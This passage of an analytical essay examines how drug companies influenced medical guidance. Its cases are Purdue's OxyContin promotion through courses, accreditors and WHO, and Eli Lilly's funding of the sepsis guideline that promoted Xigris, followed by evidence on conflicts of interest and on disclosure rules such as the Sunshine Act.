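GAO's count doesn't cover what the lecturers said about addiction, so it can't be used to check their lectures the way Bowman checked the blood-pressure courses. Purdue's own claims are better documented. OxyContin's original FDA-approved label stated that slow release was believed to reduce the drug's potential for abuse, but people who crushed the tablet got the whole dose at once. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to false marketing. According to The Guardian's *Purdue Pharma accused of 'corrupting' WHO to boost global opioid sales*, this included training sales representatives to claim wrongly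 that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids.

In 2004, Purdue's spokesman defended its courses to American Medical News, saying everyone agreed that doctors needed more information on managing pain and that Purdue had supplied it. The newspaper also noted that GAO had not linked the company's promotion to abuse of the drug. But GAO could not have tested for a link, because it lacked reliable data on abuse.

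Even a clear link would not show that the courses were responsible, because Purdue was also expanding its sales force, from 318 OxyContin representatives in 1996 to 767 in 2002. Abbott Laboratories supplied at least 300 more. By 2000 Purdue's representatives had 70,500 to 94,000 doctors on their lists and typically visited each one every three or four weeks. Sales bonuses tied to the drug grew from about $1 million in 1996 to $40 million in 2001. Patients redeemed about 34,000 coupons for a free first prescription. Less than 1% of the doctors on the sales lists went to a speaker conference in any year. Annual OxyContin prescriptions for pain other than cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, but GAO had no way to tell how much of that growth came from lectures and how much from visits.

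### The hospital accreditor

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals and now also issues guidance on AI, introduced standards in 2001 that required hospitals to assess patients' pain and treat it appropriately. A hospital that fails accreditation can lose public insurance payments, so managers wanted to know exactly what the standards required.

GAO found that in 2001 and 2002 Purdue funded nine programmes across the country to teach hospitals how to comply with the Joint Commission's pain standards and how to treat pain after surgery. Purdue was one of only two drug companies that funded the commission's own pain education programmes, and the only one that the commission allowed to distribute certain videos and a book on pain. The commission also sold these materials on its website. GAO thought Purdue's work with the commission might have helped it get into hospitals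 to promote OxyContin. In 2000 the company had created a separate sales division for hospitals, with 109 representatives.

CNN reported in 2016 that Purdue had sponsored a Joint Commission book from 2000. According to the book, doctors' worries about addiction were exaggerated, and there was no evidence that addiction was a significant problem when people took opioids for pain. A lack of evidence is weak reassurance when hardly anyone has followed patients for long enough to detect harm. With the commission's name on the cover, readers had little reason to suspect that a drug company was involved.

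*Recent advances in acute pain management* blames the Joint Commission's 2001 pain standards for over-prescribing in many hospitals, while *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* calls them well-intended but based on a mistaken view of addiction. David Baker, an executive of the commission, disputed the first charge in *History of The Joint Commission's Pain Standards* (2017). He pointed out that the standards required hospitals to assess pain and never required opioids, and that opioid prescriptions had been rising for about ten years before 2001.

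Baker was defending his employer, but anyone can check the dates. Standards introduced in 2001 cannot have started a rise that began in the early 1990s, though they may have prolonged it. That possibility is hard to test because the standards took effect at thousands of hospitals at once, leaving few comparable hospitals without them. His argument also covers only the standards, not the Purdue-funded book. The commission later revised its requirements. According to *Cancer pain assessment and management*, hospitals had until January 2018 to comply with the new ones, under which a pain score alone is inadequate and staff must consider how pain affects what the patient can do.

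### The state medical boards' book

American doctors also feared their licensing boards, which could discipline them for prescribing too many opioids. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, tried to reassure doctors with a model policy on pain. In 2004 it also urged boards to treat the undertreatment of pain as grounds for discipline. According to *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, the federation's policy and the accreditor's teaching materials were funded by industry or written by people on a prominent drug company's payroll. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that Haddox had helped with the 2004 policy while at Purdue.

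In 2007 the federation published *Responsible Opioid Prescribing*, a short book by the pain specialist Scott Fishman that explained the policy to practising doctors. Purdue, Endo and other opioid makers helped pay for it, and the *Journal* put the federation's proceeds at $280,000. State boards and others gave out more than 160,000 copies. The federation told the newspaper that it had received nearly $2 million from opioid makers since 1997.

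The book gives useful instructions on assessing risk, agreeing goals with the patient and checking whether treatment works. Its weakest advice is about patients who seem addicted. It says that behaviour such as asking for a drug by name, hoarding it or seeing several doctors to get more could be a sign of "pseudoaddiction", in which a patient seeks drugs only because the pain is undertreated. A doctor who accepts this diagnosis may respond by raising the dose.

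The term came from a 1989 article by David Weissman and the same J. David Haddox, about one 17-year-old with leukaemia. Greene and Chambers, in *Pseudoaddiction: Fact or Fiction?* (2015), found 224 articles that discussed the idea and none that had tested it. Some patients in pain surely do behave this way, but the book gave doctors no tested method of telling them from patients who were becoming addicted, and confusing the two could be fatal.

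### The World Health Organization

The claim that addiction was rare later appeared in WHO's *Ensuring balance in national policies on controlled substances* (2011), which advised governments on laws that control opioids and other medicines. The guidance stated that opioids are safe when doctors follow established dosage rules and that there was "no need to fear accidental death or dependence". As evidence, it cited a systematic review in which 0.43% of patients with no history of substance abuse abused their opioids and 0.05% became dependent.

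The review excluded patients with a history of substance abuse, who are at greatest risk. A later review by Vowles and colleagues (2015) estimated that 8% to 12% of patients with long-term pain became addicted. Those estimates are at least 160 times the WHO figure, though part of the gap comes from differences in patients and definitions. In the same sentence, WHO also promised safety from accidental death, which neither percentage measures.

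Most of the declared money was public. The European Commission funded the project, with support from the Dutch and French governments, the Open Society Institute and the International Association for the Study of Pain. WHO staff and researchers at universities in Lancaster and Aachen prepared the text, and a group of experts discussed the final draft. Some of the experts and advisers declared company ties. One had received small sums from Janssen and other drug companies for talks, brochures and training, and another had colleagues in the same unit who took money from Grünenthal, Janssen and Mundipharma. Mundipharma belongs to the family that owned Purdue.

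In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused Purdue of funding organisations, people and research to influence this guidance and a 2012 WHO guideline on pain in children (*Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence*, 2019). The 2012 guideline set no maximum dose of strong opioids for children, and the American societies had said much the same of most opioids in 1997. The report's strongest evidence on money concerns a group at the University of Wisconsin, which wrote the 2000 guideline that WHO updated in 2011. According to the report's notes (Katherine Clark's office, 2019), the group took more than $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010. Its founder, David Joranson, had been vice-chairman of the 1997 committee.

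WHO withdrew both documents within weeks. In its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019), WHO cited concerns about "perceived conflicts of interest" that certain experts had declared, and said the advice no longer matched the evidence. WHO did not accept that Purdue had corrupted it.

Palliative care groups objected to the withdrawal. IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019) calls the congressional report false and denies that any company initiated, funded or influenced the guidance. The signatories also complained that the politicians' offices contacted none of the people whom the report accused. Radbruch (2020), who had chaired the 2011 expert group, described the report as "rather biased". He had his own work to defend, but the report does have weaknesses. Its notes state that more than 600 scholars cited the 1980 letter inaccurately,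 but Leung and colleagues found 608 citations in total, not all of them wrong. Clark's office also faulted the children's guideline for ignoring what American agencies "had already found" about adult doses above 90 milligrams a day (measured as morphine), but the agency document in the report's notes dates from 2016, four years after the guideline.

Undertreated pain was also a real problem. The 2011 guidance estimated that 80% of the world's people had no access to morphine for pain relief, and that 5.5 million people with terminal cancer suffered each year without adequate treatment. Its false statement about addiction does not invalidate those figures. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2019) objected that the withdrawal would leave doctors without support in countries that lack laws on the subject, and the association reaffirmed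 this in 2024. WHO (2025) has since issued new guidance that still aims for both access and safety. Its advice on children has become much stricter, as the title of Pain News Network's *WHO Guideline Only Recommends Opioids for Children Who Are Dying* indicates.

### How much did the advice matter?

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on Purdue's overall effect. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe such drugs on three-part forms, with one copy for the state. Purdue's internal documents show that it saw these rules as a serious obstacle to sales, and suggest that it marketed the drug less in those states. In the years after the launch, OxyContin supply per person was more than 50% lower there than in other states. The five states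 had higher rates of overdose deaths than the others before the launch, but lower rates soon afterwards. Their overdose deaths were still growing more slowly 20 years later, long after they had stopped using the forms.

The companies did not choose which states had such forms, so this comparison largely avoids the selection problem in studies of lunches and lectures. However, it measures the combined effect of several things, including the drug, the sales visits, the courses and the paperwork that made doctors hesitate. The 1997 national statement circulated in New York as well as Florida, and the national hospital standards applied in both. If this guidance alone had been enough to drive prescribing, the five states with the forms should have caught up with the others. They did not, so either the guidance needed the sales campaign to have its full effect, or the forms made doctors cautious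 enough to resist both.

In a 2018 study of 369,139 doctors who prescribed opioids to Medicare patients, Hadland and colleagues found that 7% had received opioid-related payments, often meals, in 2014. Those doctors wrote 9.3% more opioid prescriptions in 2015 than the others, after adjustment for their earlier prescribing. A 2019 study found that a county's deaths from prescription opioids were 18% higher for each additional standard deviation in the number of payments companies had made to doctors there a year earlier.

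Companies may have spent more in counties where doctors already prescribed heavily, so the county figures are weak evidence of causation. They are also of little use for studying guidance, because the federal payment data omit most grants to societies, accreditors and publishers, as well as much course funding. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for those grants.

### The 2016 CDC guideline

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own *Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain*. The agency excluded outside experts who had financial or promotional ties to companies whose products the guideline might affect. Some pain doctors and patient groups complained that several advisers had campaigned against opioid prescribing, but Rodwin would not call a strong opinion of this kind a conflict of interest. Roger Chou, one of the guideline's three authors,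 had also led the evidence review for the pain societies' 2009 guideline.

The CDC found no study lasting a year or more that compared opioids with other treatment, or with none, for their effect on patients' pain or ability to function. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments for long-term pain, to start with low doses, and to avoid or carefully justify doses equivalent to 90 milligrams or more of morphine a day. The advice did not cover cancer treatment or end-of-life care.

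Doctors seem to have followed the guideline. Bohnert, Guy and Losby (2018) found that the opioid prescribing rate was falling by about 23 prescriptions per 100,000 people each month before the guideline, and by about 57 each month after it. Some state laws and insurers' rules changed in the same period, so the whole difference can't be credited to the guideline. But no company was sending representatives to promote it, so it is better evidence than Purdue's courses that written advice can change prescribing.

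According to *Opioid deprescribing*, some policies that claimed to follow the CDC guideline went further than it recommended. They treated its doses and durations as hard limits and led doctors to cut patients off abruptly or stop seeing them. The review links these practices to more suicides and more use of illegal opioids. The guideline told doctors to justify high doses carefully, which left room for their judgement, but insurers' software and state laws could enforce only the number. The people who wrote the guideline publicly warned against such uses in 2019, and in 2022 the CDC took the dose thresholds out of its main recommendations.

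## A sepsis guideline funded by a drug's maker

The CDC's opioid thresholds began as advice and became binding when insurers and state legislatures adopted them. More than a decade earlier, the intensive care specialists who wrote a sepsis guideline also turned part of it into a checklist for hospitals. Eli Lilly, which made one of the recommended drugs, paid for most of the work.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Lilly's drug drotrecogin alfa, sold as Xigris, was a manufactured version of a natural protein that limits clotting and inflammation.

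### The first trial

The case for Xigris rested on a single trial, PROWESS, which Bernard, Vincent and colleagues (2001) reported in *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis*. Doctors at 164 centres in 11 countries randomly assigned patients with severe sepsis to the drug or a placebo. Within 28 days, 259 of 840 patients on the placebo had died (30.8%), against 210 of 850 on the drug (24.7%). That difference of 6.1 percentage points means about one life saved for every 16 patients treated. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on the placebo.

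The researchers, three of whom worked for Lilly, had planned to enrol 2,280 patients but stopped early because the drug's benefit among the first 1,520 had passed a threshold set in advance. Stopping was defensible, since continuing would have meant giving a placebo to people who might die without the drug. But chance can also push a result past the threshold, so trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate how well the drug works.

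*Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, a study of the drug's use in Britain, lists other doubts. The protocol and the cell stock used to make the drug both changed during recruitment, the benefit seemed confined to the sickest patients, and follow-up ended at 28 days, when some survivors were still in hospital. The FDA's advisers split 10 to 10, and the agency approved Xigris in 2001 for patients at high risk of death. It also asked for further trials in children and less severely ill adults.

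### Lilly's campaign

Xigris sold far less than Lilly had hoped. One treatment cost $6,800, according to the American newspaper the Sun Journal (2006). Eichacker, Natanson and Danner (2006), three doctors at the US National Institutes of Health, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* article *Surviving sepsis* that Lilly's subsequent marketing plan lay behind the new sepsis guideline. As an FDA adviser, Eichacker had voted against approving the drug, so he already had a firm opinion on the subject.

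*The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006), a post on a blog critical of drug marketing, reproduces much of their article. In 2002 Lilly hired a public relations firm, Belsito and Company, to promote Xigris to doctors and the trade press and to spread the word that hospitals were rationing the drug because of its price. Lilly gave $1.8 million to a group of doctors and ethicists, who formed a task force on rationing in intensive care. The plan also included a "Surviving Sepsis Campaign" to raise awareness of sepsis and build momentum for treatment guidelines.

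Doctors who joined the campaign saw it as a project of their own profession. The Hospitalist's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* explains that two intensive care societies and the International Sepsis Forum ran it, hoping to cut deaths from severe sepsis by 25% in five years. Any company could contribute, and two besides Lilly did. But Lilly supplied more than 90% of the money for the launch and the guideline, and many participants had financial or other ties to it, according to Eichacker and Natanson (2008) in *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures*. They also accepted that many contributors surely saw the campaign as a way to save lives.

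The guideline appeared in March 2004. Its panel graded each recommendation by the type of study behind it, and Xigris received a B because one large randomised trial was enough for that grade. Antibiotics and fluids got a D or an E because few such trials had been run on them. Doctors who are sure that antibiotics save lives can't ethically withhold them from half their patients. Anyone who read the grades as a ranking of treatments would have put a disputed new drug above antibiotics. The panel could reach this result by applying its scale honestly, because the scale gave higher grades to treatments that somebody had paid to test and took no account of disputes about the test.

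The guideline's omissions are harder to excuse. Its supplement used data from a later study of Xigris but didn't point out the higher rate of serious bleeding in that study, 6.5% of patients within 28 days. It also didn't mention ADDRESS, a trial in less severely ill adults that had stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guideline, according to KPBS's *Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006), but the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined. The journal that published the guideline had invited Dante Landucci, an intensive care doctor, to write an editorial on it. He said the journal cut his mention of the society's refusal.

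Others could see the weakness in the evidence by 2005. *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy* (Wiedermann and Kaneider, 2005) combined the PROWESS and ADDRESS trials. Patients on the drug had 0.92 times the risk of death of those on a placebo, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.02, so the drug might have made no difference. However, most ADDRESS patients were at low risk, so this was not a clean test of the drug in the patients for whom regulators had approved it.

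### From guideline to checklist

In mid-2004 the campaign moved to a third phase, again with Lilly's money. It grouped selected recommendations from the guideline into "bundles", short lists of steps that hospitals should complete for every patient with severe sepsis. Xigris was on the list for the first 24 hours. *Severe sepsis bundles* told staff to give it according to the intensive care unit's own policy and, if they did not, to "document why the patient did not qualify".

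A lecture affects a hospital only through the doctors who hear it, remember it and agree with it. Unconvinced doctors carry on as before, and nobody records that they did. With a checklist, doctors have to write down a reason only if they leave out the drug. A checklist also reaches night staff who missed the lecture, and it stays in force until somebody rewrites it. Managers can count the completed steps and compare hospitals, and a regulator or insurer can tie money to the results.

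Scoring can add to the pressure. *The impact of compliance with 6-hour and 24-hour sepsis bundles* followed 69 patients whose condition called for the 24-hour list. Staff met the target for ventilator pressure in 85% of cases and for blood sugar in 64%, and gave steroids in 43%, but considered Xigris in only 30%. A patient's care counted as compliant only if staff had completed every step, so the overall score could not be higher than the lowest individual score, and it was also 30%. To improve it, the hospital would first have had to consider Xigris for more patients. But considering the drug did not require giving it, and a sceptical hospital could write a policy under which few patients qualified.

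The campaign lobbied state governments to adopt the bundles and tried to bring in the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor that had worked with Purdue on pain. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a list that India's intensive care society drew up for its hospitals, repeated the Xigris step without the line about patients who did not qualify. Sepsis bundles eventually became an official measure in the United States, but Xigris had left the market by then. One of the campaign's leaders has been a steward of the federal version since 2015.

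The campaign seems to have done little to sell Xigris. MM+M reported that sales in the first half of 2006 were $98 million, 16% lower than a year earlier. Sales might have fallen further without the guideline, but doctors were not prescribing the drug just because a checklist included it.

### The replies

Eli Lilly's *In Response To A Letter To The Editor* (2006) defends the grants as proper. The company said that its only role in the guideline was to fund the campaign, which had worked independently, and that it had disclosed the money. All of this may be true, but Lilly could benefit from the guideline without editing it. It funded the work when its drug had a large positive trial and the older treatments did not, and such a trial was enough for a high grade on the panel's scale.

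Some doctors defended the campaign too. The medical blogger doctorrw (2007), in *Perspectives on industry and sepsis*, summarised an article arguing that no public money was available for such a large project. After the 2008 edition of the guideline weakened its recommendation of Xigris, doctorrw (2008), in *Eli Lilly and the Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*, wrote that the guideline's authors had followed the evidence, proving the critics wrong. But the change also fits the critics' account, because the 2008 edition was the first without industry money and further trials had failed in the meantime.

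In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2023), campaign leaders Dellinger, Rhodes and colleagues wrote that safeguards had kept industry money away from decisions on recommendations, but that the criticism showed the need to put the campaign's funding "beyond reproach". The societies stopped taking company money and paid for the work themselves, with grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. The International Sepsis Forum, which still accepted industry funding, gave up its part in running the campaign.

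### The second trial

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency concluded that no later study had reproduced the PROWESS result and asked Lilly for a new trial, according to the agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy*. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported the new trial's results. Within 28 days, 26.4% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 24.2% on the placebo (relative risk 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.28).

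A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, provided that chance is the only source of error. The second trial's interval runs from 8% fewer deaths to 28% more, so the trial did not show that Xigris killed people. But the 19% reduction in PROWESS is well outside that range. The patients differed somewhat, since everyone in the second trial had septic shock, but the drug's benefit ought to have been easiest to see in people that ill.

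Lilly paid for the second trial. The company withdrew Xigris worldwide on 25 October 2011 (FDA, 2011), seven months before a journal published the full results. Fifteen years later, *Sepsis-induced coagulopathy*, a German review, finds too little evidence to recommend this type of drug routinely, but leaves open whether carefully tailored doses could help some patients.

Nobody can know what a panel without Lilly's money would have written in 2004. It would have read the same trial, and American and European regulators had already approved the drug. The case for undue influence is stronger after the guideline was published, when the campaign put Xigris on a checklist even as the evidence for it was getting worse.

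### How common are conflicts among guideline authors?

Ties between guideline authors and companies are common. Choudhry and colleagues (2002), in *JAMA*, surveyed authors of 44 guidelines on common diseases. Of the 100 who replied, 87% had some link with the drug industry, and 59% had links with companies whose drugs their own guideline considered. Only 7% thought their own ties had influenced the recommendations, but 19% thought their co-authors' ties had. The 87% figure is probably near the top of the plausible range, because almost half of those approached did not answer and the survey counted many kinds of contact.

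Neuman and colleagues (2011, *BMJ*) found financial conflicts of interest among 150 of the 288 panel members (52%) who worked on 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. The share was 16% on panels with government sponsors and 69% on the others. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* reports conflicts for 53% of authors across 45 Danish guidelines. Only one of those guidelines contained a statement about conflicts of interest.

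Direct payment for a guideline, as in the Xigris case, may be much rarer than company ties among panel members. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 47 organisations that said they barred companies from funding guidelines directly, and only three had published a guideline that disclosed such funding. But of 41 organisations that said most panel members must be free of conflicts, 25 had published a guideline in which most members disclosed company ties.

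### Do conflicted panels recommend more?

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared documents with and without financial conflicts. A relative risk above 1 means the documents with conflicts recommended the drug or device more often.

| Type of document | Number pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
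|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Drug and device advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | – | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Nejstgaard and colleagues also put the result for guidelines another way. Someone who read 9.1 conflicted guidelines in place of 9.1 unconflicted ones would expect to meet one extra favourable recommendation. If *p* is the share of unconflicted guidelines that are favourable, then

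*p* × (1.26 − 1) = 1/9.1, so *p* is about 42%.

The matching share for conflicted guidelines is about 53% (42% × 1.26). The ends of the confidence interval for 1.26 give a range of 39% to 71%.

The interval includes 1, the value for no difference, so the whole gap among these 86 guidelines could be due to chance. The data also fit a rise of more than two-thirds, so they don't show that conflicts have no effect. The combined figure excludes 1, but the researchers added that analysis after the fact, and most of the documents in it are not guidelines.

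A confidence interval also accounts only for chance. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents could differ in ways other than their authors' finances, for instance by covering different drugs. The selection problem in studies of payments to doctors arises here too. The cleanest comparisons are in two studies that each compared one conflicted guideline with one unconflicted guideline. In each pair, only the conflicted guideline was favourable, but two pairs is a very small sample.

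Other errors would hide an effect. Eleven of the studies relied on what authors had disclosed, so some panels with conflicts were probably counted as having none. Panels without conflicts also read company-funded trials, which reach favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other trials. That would make the two groups of guidelines look more alike than if the research were neutral.

Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises readers to use documents by authors without financial conflicts where they can, and to read the others with caution. A 2023 guide for doctors, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, says it is uncertain how much these conflicts influence guidelines. Both positions are reasonable, because a doctor choosing between two equally careful guidelines loses nothing by picking the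 one without the conflict.

According to *ENGINE*, a 2024 paper on how surgeons should write guidelines, the share of strong recommendations in one guideline fell from 27% to 5% between editions after its panel adopted stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Most of the drop was in strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence. Comparing editions of the same guideline avoids differences in disease and drug, but the panel's members, methods and evidence can all change between editions, so the new rules may not account for the whole fall.

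## What disclosure and independence rules achieved in medicine

Medicine has tried several remedies besides stricter rules for guideline panels. Governments, hospitals and accreditors have made companies publish their payments to doctors, kept sponsors away from course content, limited sales visits and paid for advice that no company controls. The most popular remedy has been disclosure, which means telling the audience about a conflict of interest without removing it. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets everyone involved continue as before.

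### Disclosure experiments

Disclosure protects listeners only if they correct for the bias by roughly the right amount and the adviser doesn't respond by becoming more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both conditions with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the value, earning more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of these, estimators could read about this incentive in large bold type under the suggestion.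 Advisers also recorded their own best estimate, for which they could earn extra money, so the researchers could measure how far each suggestion departed from what the adviser believed.

| What earned the adviser more | Average suggestion | Average excess over the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

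The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, and they may have expected the estimator to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate.

Without the warning, an estimator needed to take about 10% off the average suggestion to reach the true value (2.00/20.16). With the warning, the estimator needed to take off about 25% (6.00/24.16). The warning showed the direction of the bias but not its size, which the warning itself had increased. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discounted too little.

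In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to guess high or low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

A later replication, which used house prices instead of coins, again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure, but it found little or no effect on the listeners. There is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure can make advice more biased than that it makes listeners' judgements worse.

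Other researchers have objected that real advisers have reputations and professional norms, which the students in the coin-jar experiments lacked. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three studies that tested these conditions. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker reply that advisers in these experiments often knew their advice was wrong, so disclosure mostly deterred provable lies. Doctors who recommend a sponsor's drug usually believe in it, and it is hard to prove that money affected their belief.

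Cain was defending an earlier result, but the distinction is fair. Bowman's two blood-pressure courses were slanted through emphasis and word choice, which no listener could have reported as a lie. The coin-jar advisers, though, earned cash directly for each high guess, and a lecturer's reward is usually less immediate. The experiment is a reason to expect disclosure to backfire to some extent, but not a basis for estimating how much.

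Disclosure seems to work better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein report three experiments with real money in which some advisers gave up a conflict so they would have none to disclose. Doctors can do this by refusing speaking fees, but a company's own employees can't avoid their conflict in the same way.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also lower trust in advice and yet increase compliance, as Sah (2023) describes in *The paradox of disclosure*. A patient whose surgeon mentions a financial interest in a device may worry that refusing it would look like an accusation. According to Cain and Banker, this pressure eases when people can decide without the adviser watching.

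### Company-funded trials

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested disclosure on doctors reading about research, where no adviser is present to exert social pressure. They showed 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied at random in rigour, and each summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or did not mention funding.

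The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were more willing to prescribe based on the good ones. But they also trusted company-funded trials less and publicly funded ones most, NEJM Clinician reports. They marked down company-funded trials regardless of quality, which worried the researchers, who thought rigour should matter more than funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

Discounting all company-funded trials by the same amount penalises a large, careful trial as heavily as a small, sloppy one, but a trial's summary doesn't show everything that can go wrong. The first trial of Xigris, Lilly's sepsis drug, looked rigorous, yet a later trial failed to reproduce its result. Doctors who had discounted the first trial only because Lilly paid for it would have been right, though one case can't justify discounting every company-funded trial.

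The finding may also be fragile. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog, the participants knew the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists who read about a trial of an invented antipsychotic didn't judge it differently when they knew a company had paid for it. Those who met with sales representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

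### Public registers of payments

The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 has required drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals since August 2013, and the public has been able to search those payments in the federal Open Payments database since September 2014 (*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*). Companies must report the value, nature and purpose of payments of $10 or more, though much course funding is exempt, and can face combined penalties of up to $1.15 million (Cheng, Duan and Zhou 2025, *From symbolism to substance*).

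For 2025, 1,833 companies reported $3.92 billion in payments unrelated to research, including royalties, consulting fees and lunches (CMS's *Data Overview*). The 2024 total was $3.33 billion, according to CMS (2025), the agency that runs the database. Disclosure has not ended these payments, although they might have been higher without it.

The best evidence on prescribing comes from Massachusetts, which passed its own disclosure law in 2009. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared doctors there with similar doctors in other states over 48 months and found that the Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for brand-name drugs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* puts the fall at about 4% of prescriptions for marketed drugs. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared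 doctors on either side of the state border and found that prescriptions fell for all three groups of drugs studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics).

Generic prescriptions fell too, so some patients may have gone without a drug they needed (University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*). Chao and Larkin suggest that the fall in their own data was more benign, because company meals had led doctors to prescribe drugs to people who didn't need any.

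Chao and Larkin also found that prescribing changed before the state published any data. Patients hadn't seen the data, so they can't have caused the change. Some doctors probably altered their habits to avoid looking biased. The federal Act had a similar effect in parts of New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island that border Massachusetts or Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. New prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by 7% in these border areas relative to the neighbouring counties, and the fall was clearest after companies started reporting but before the reports were public.

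Embarrassment doesn't change every doctor's behavior. Those who took the most from companies showed no significant change after the Massachusetts disclosure law, and Chao and Larkin thought only stronger measures, such as bans, would influence them.

It is hard to know how much of the Massachusetts effect came from disclosure, because the same law banned gifts and made companies adopt a code of conduct. Maine and West Virginia had weaker laws, which had negligible effects on prescribing, according to HealthExec's *AIM*. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* cites a high-quality study in which gift restrictions slowed the uptake of new drugs more than disclosure did.

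Cheng and colleagues compared four states that had early disclosure laws with similar states that had none, and concluded that such laws work only when they are comprehensive and enforced. This is plausible, but their results give it little support. When the federal Act took effect, travel payments in Maryland fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts, which suggests that the Massachusetts law had already cut them. The other three comparisons were not statistically significant, but the estimate for Minnesota was larger, at 51%, and narrowly missed significance. Each comparison covered only two states over four years. The researchers found no effect of the Massachusetts law on meals, which reach far more doctors than travel does.

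In 2021 the government extended the Act to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also prescribe. In the most recent test, *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 440,136 of these prescribers with doctors. They estimated that the extension raised the newly covered prescribers' share of generics by 0.23 percentage points, or about two prescriptions in every thousand, which they judged too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of these prescriptions, which left less room for improvement than in 2009.

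Few patients use the register. In a national survey reported in *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry*, only 12.9% of people in 2016 knew that payment data were public, up from 9.8% in 2014, and 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had taken money. But according to *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, people's trust in their own doctors fell after the data were published, whether or not they knew of any payments to those doctors. Some doctors who accept no payments must therefore have lost trust too.

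The register has been much more useful to researchers. Carey and colleagues used it to estimate how payments affect doctors' prescribing, and anyone can now use it to check whether an American doctor on a guideline panel has failed to declare a payment.

### Separating course money from course content

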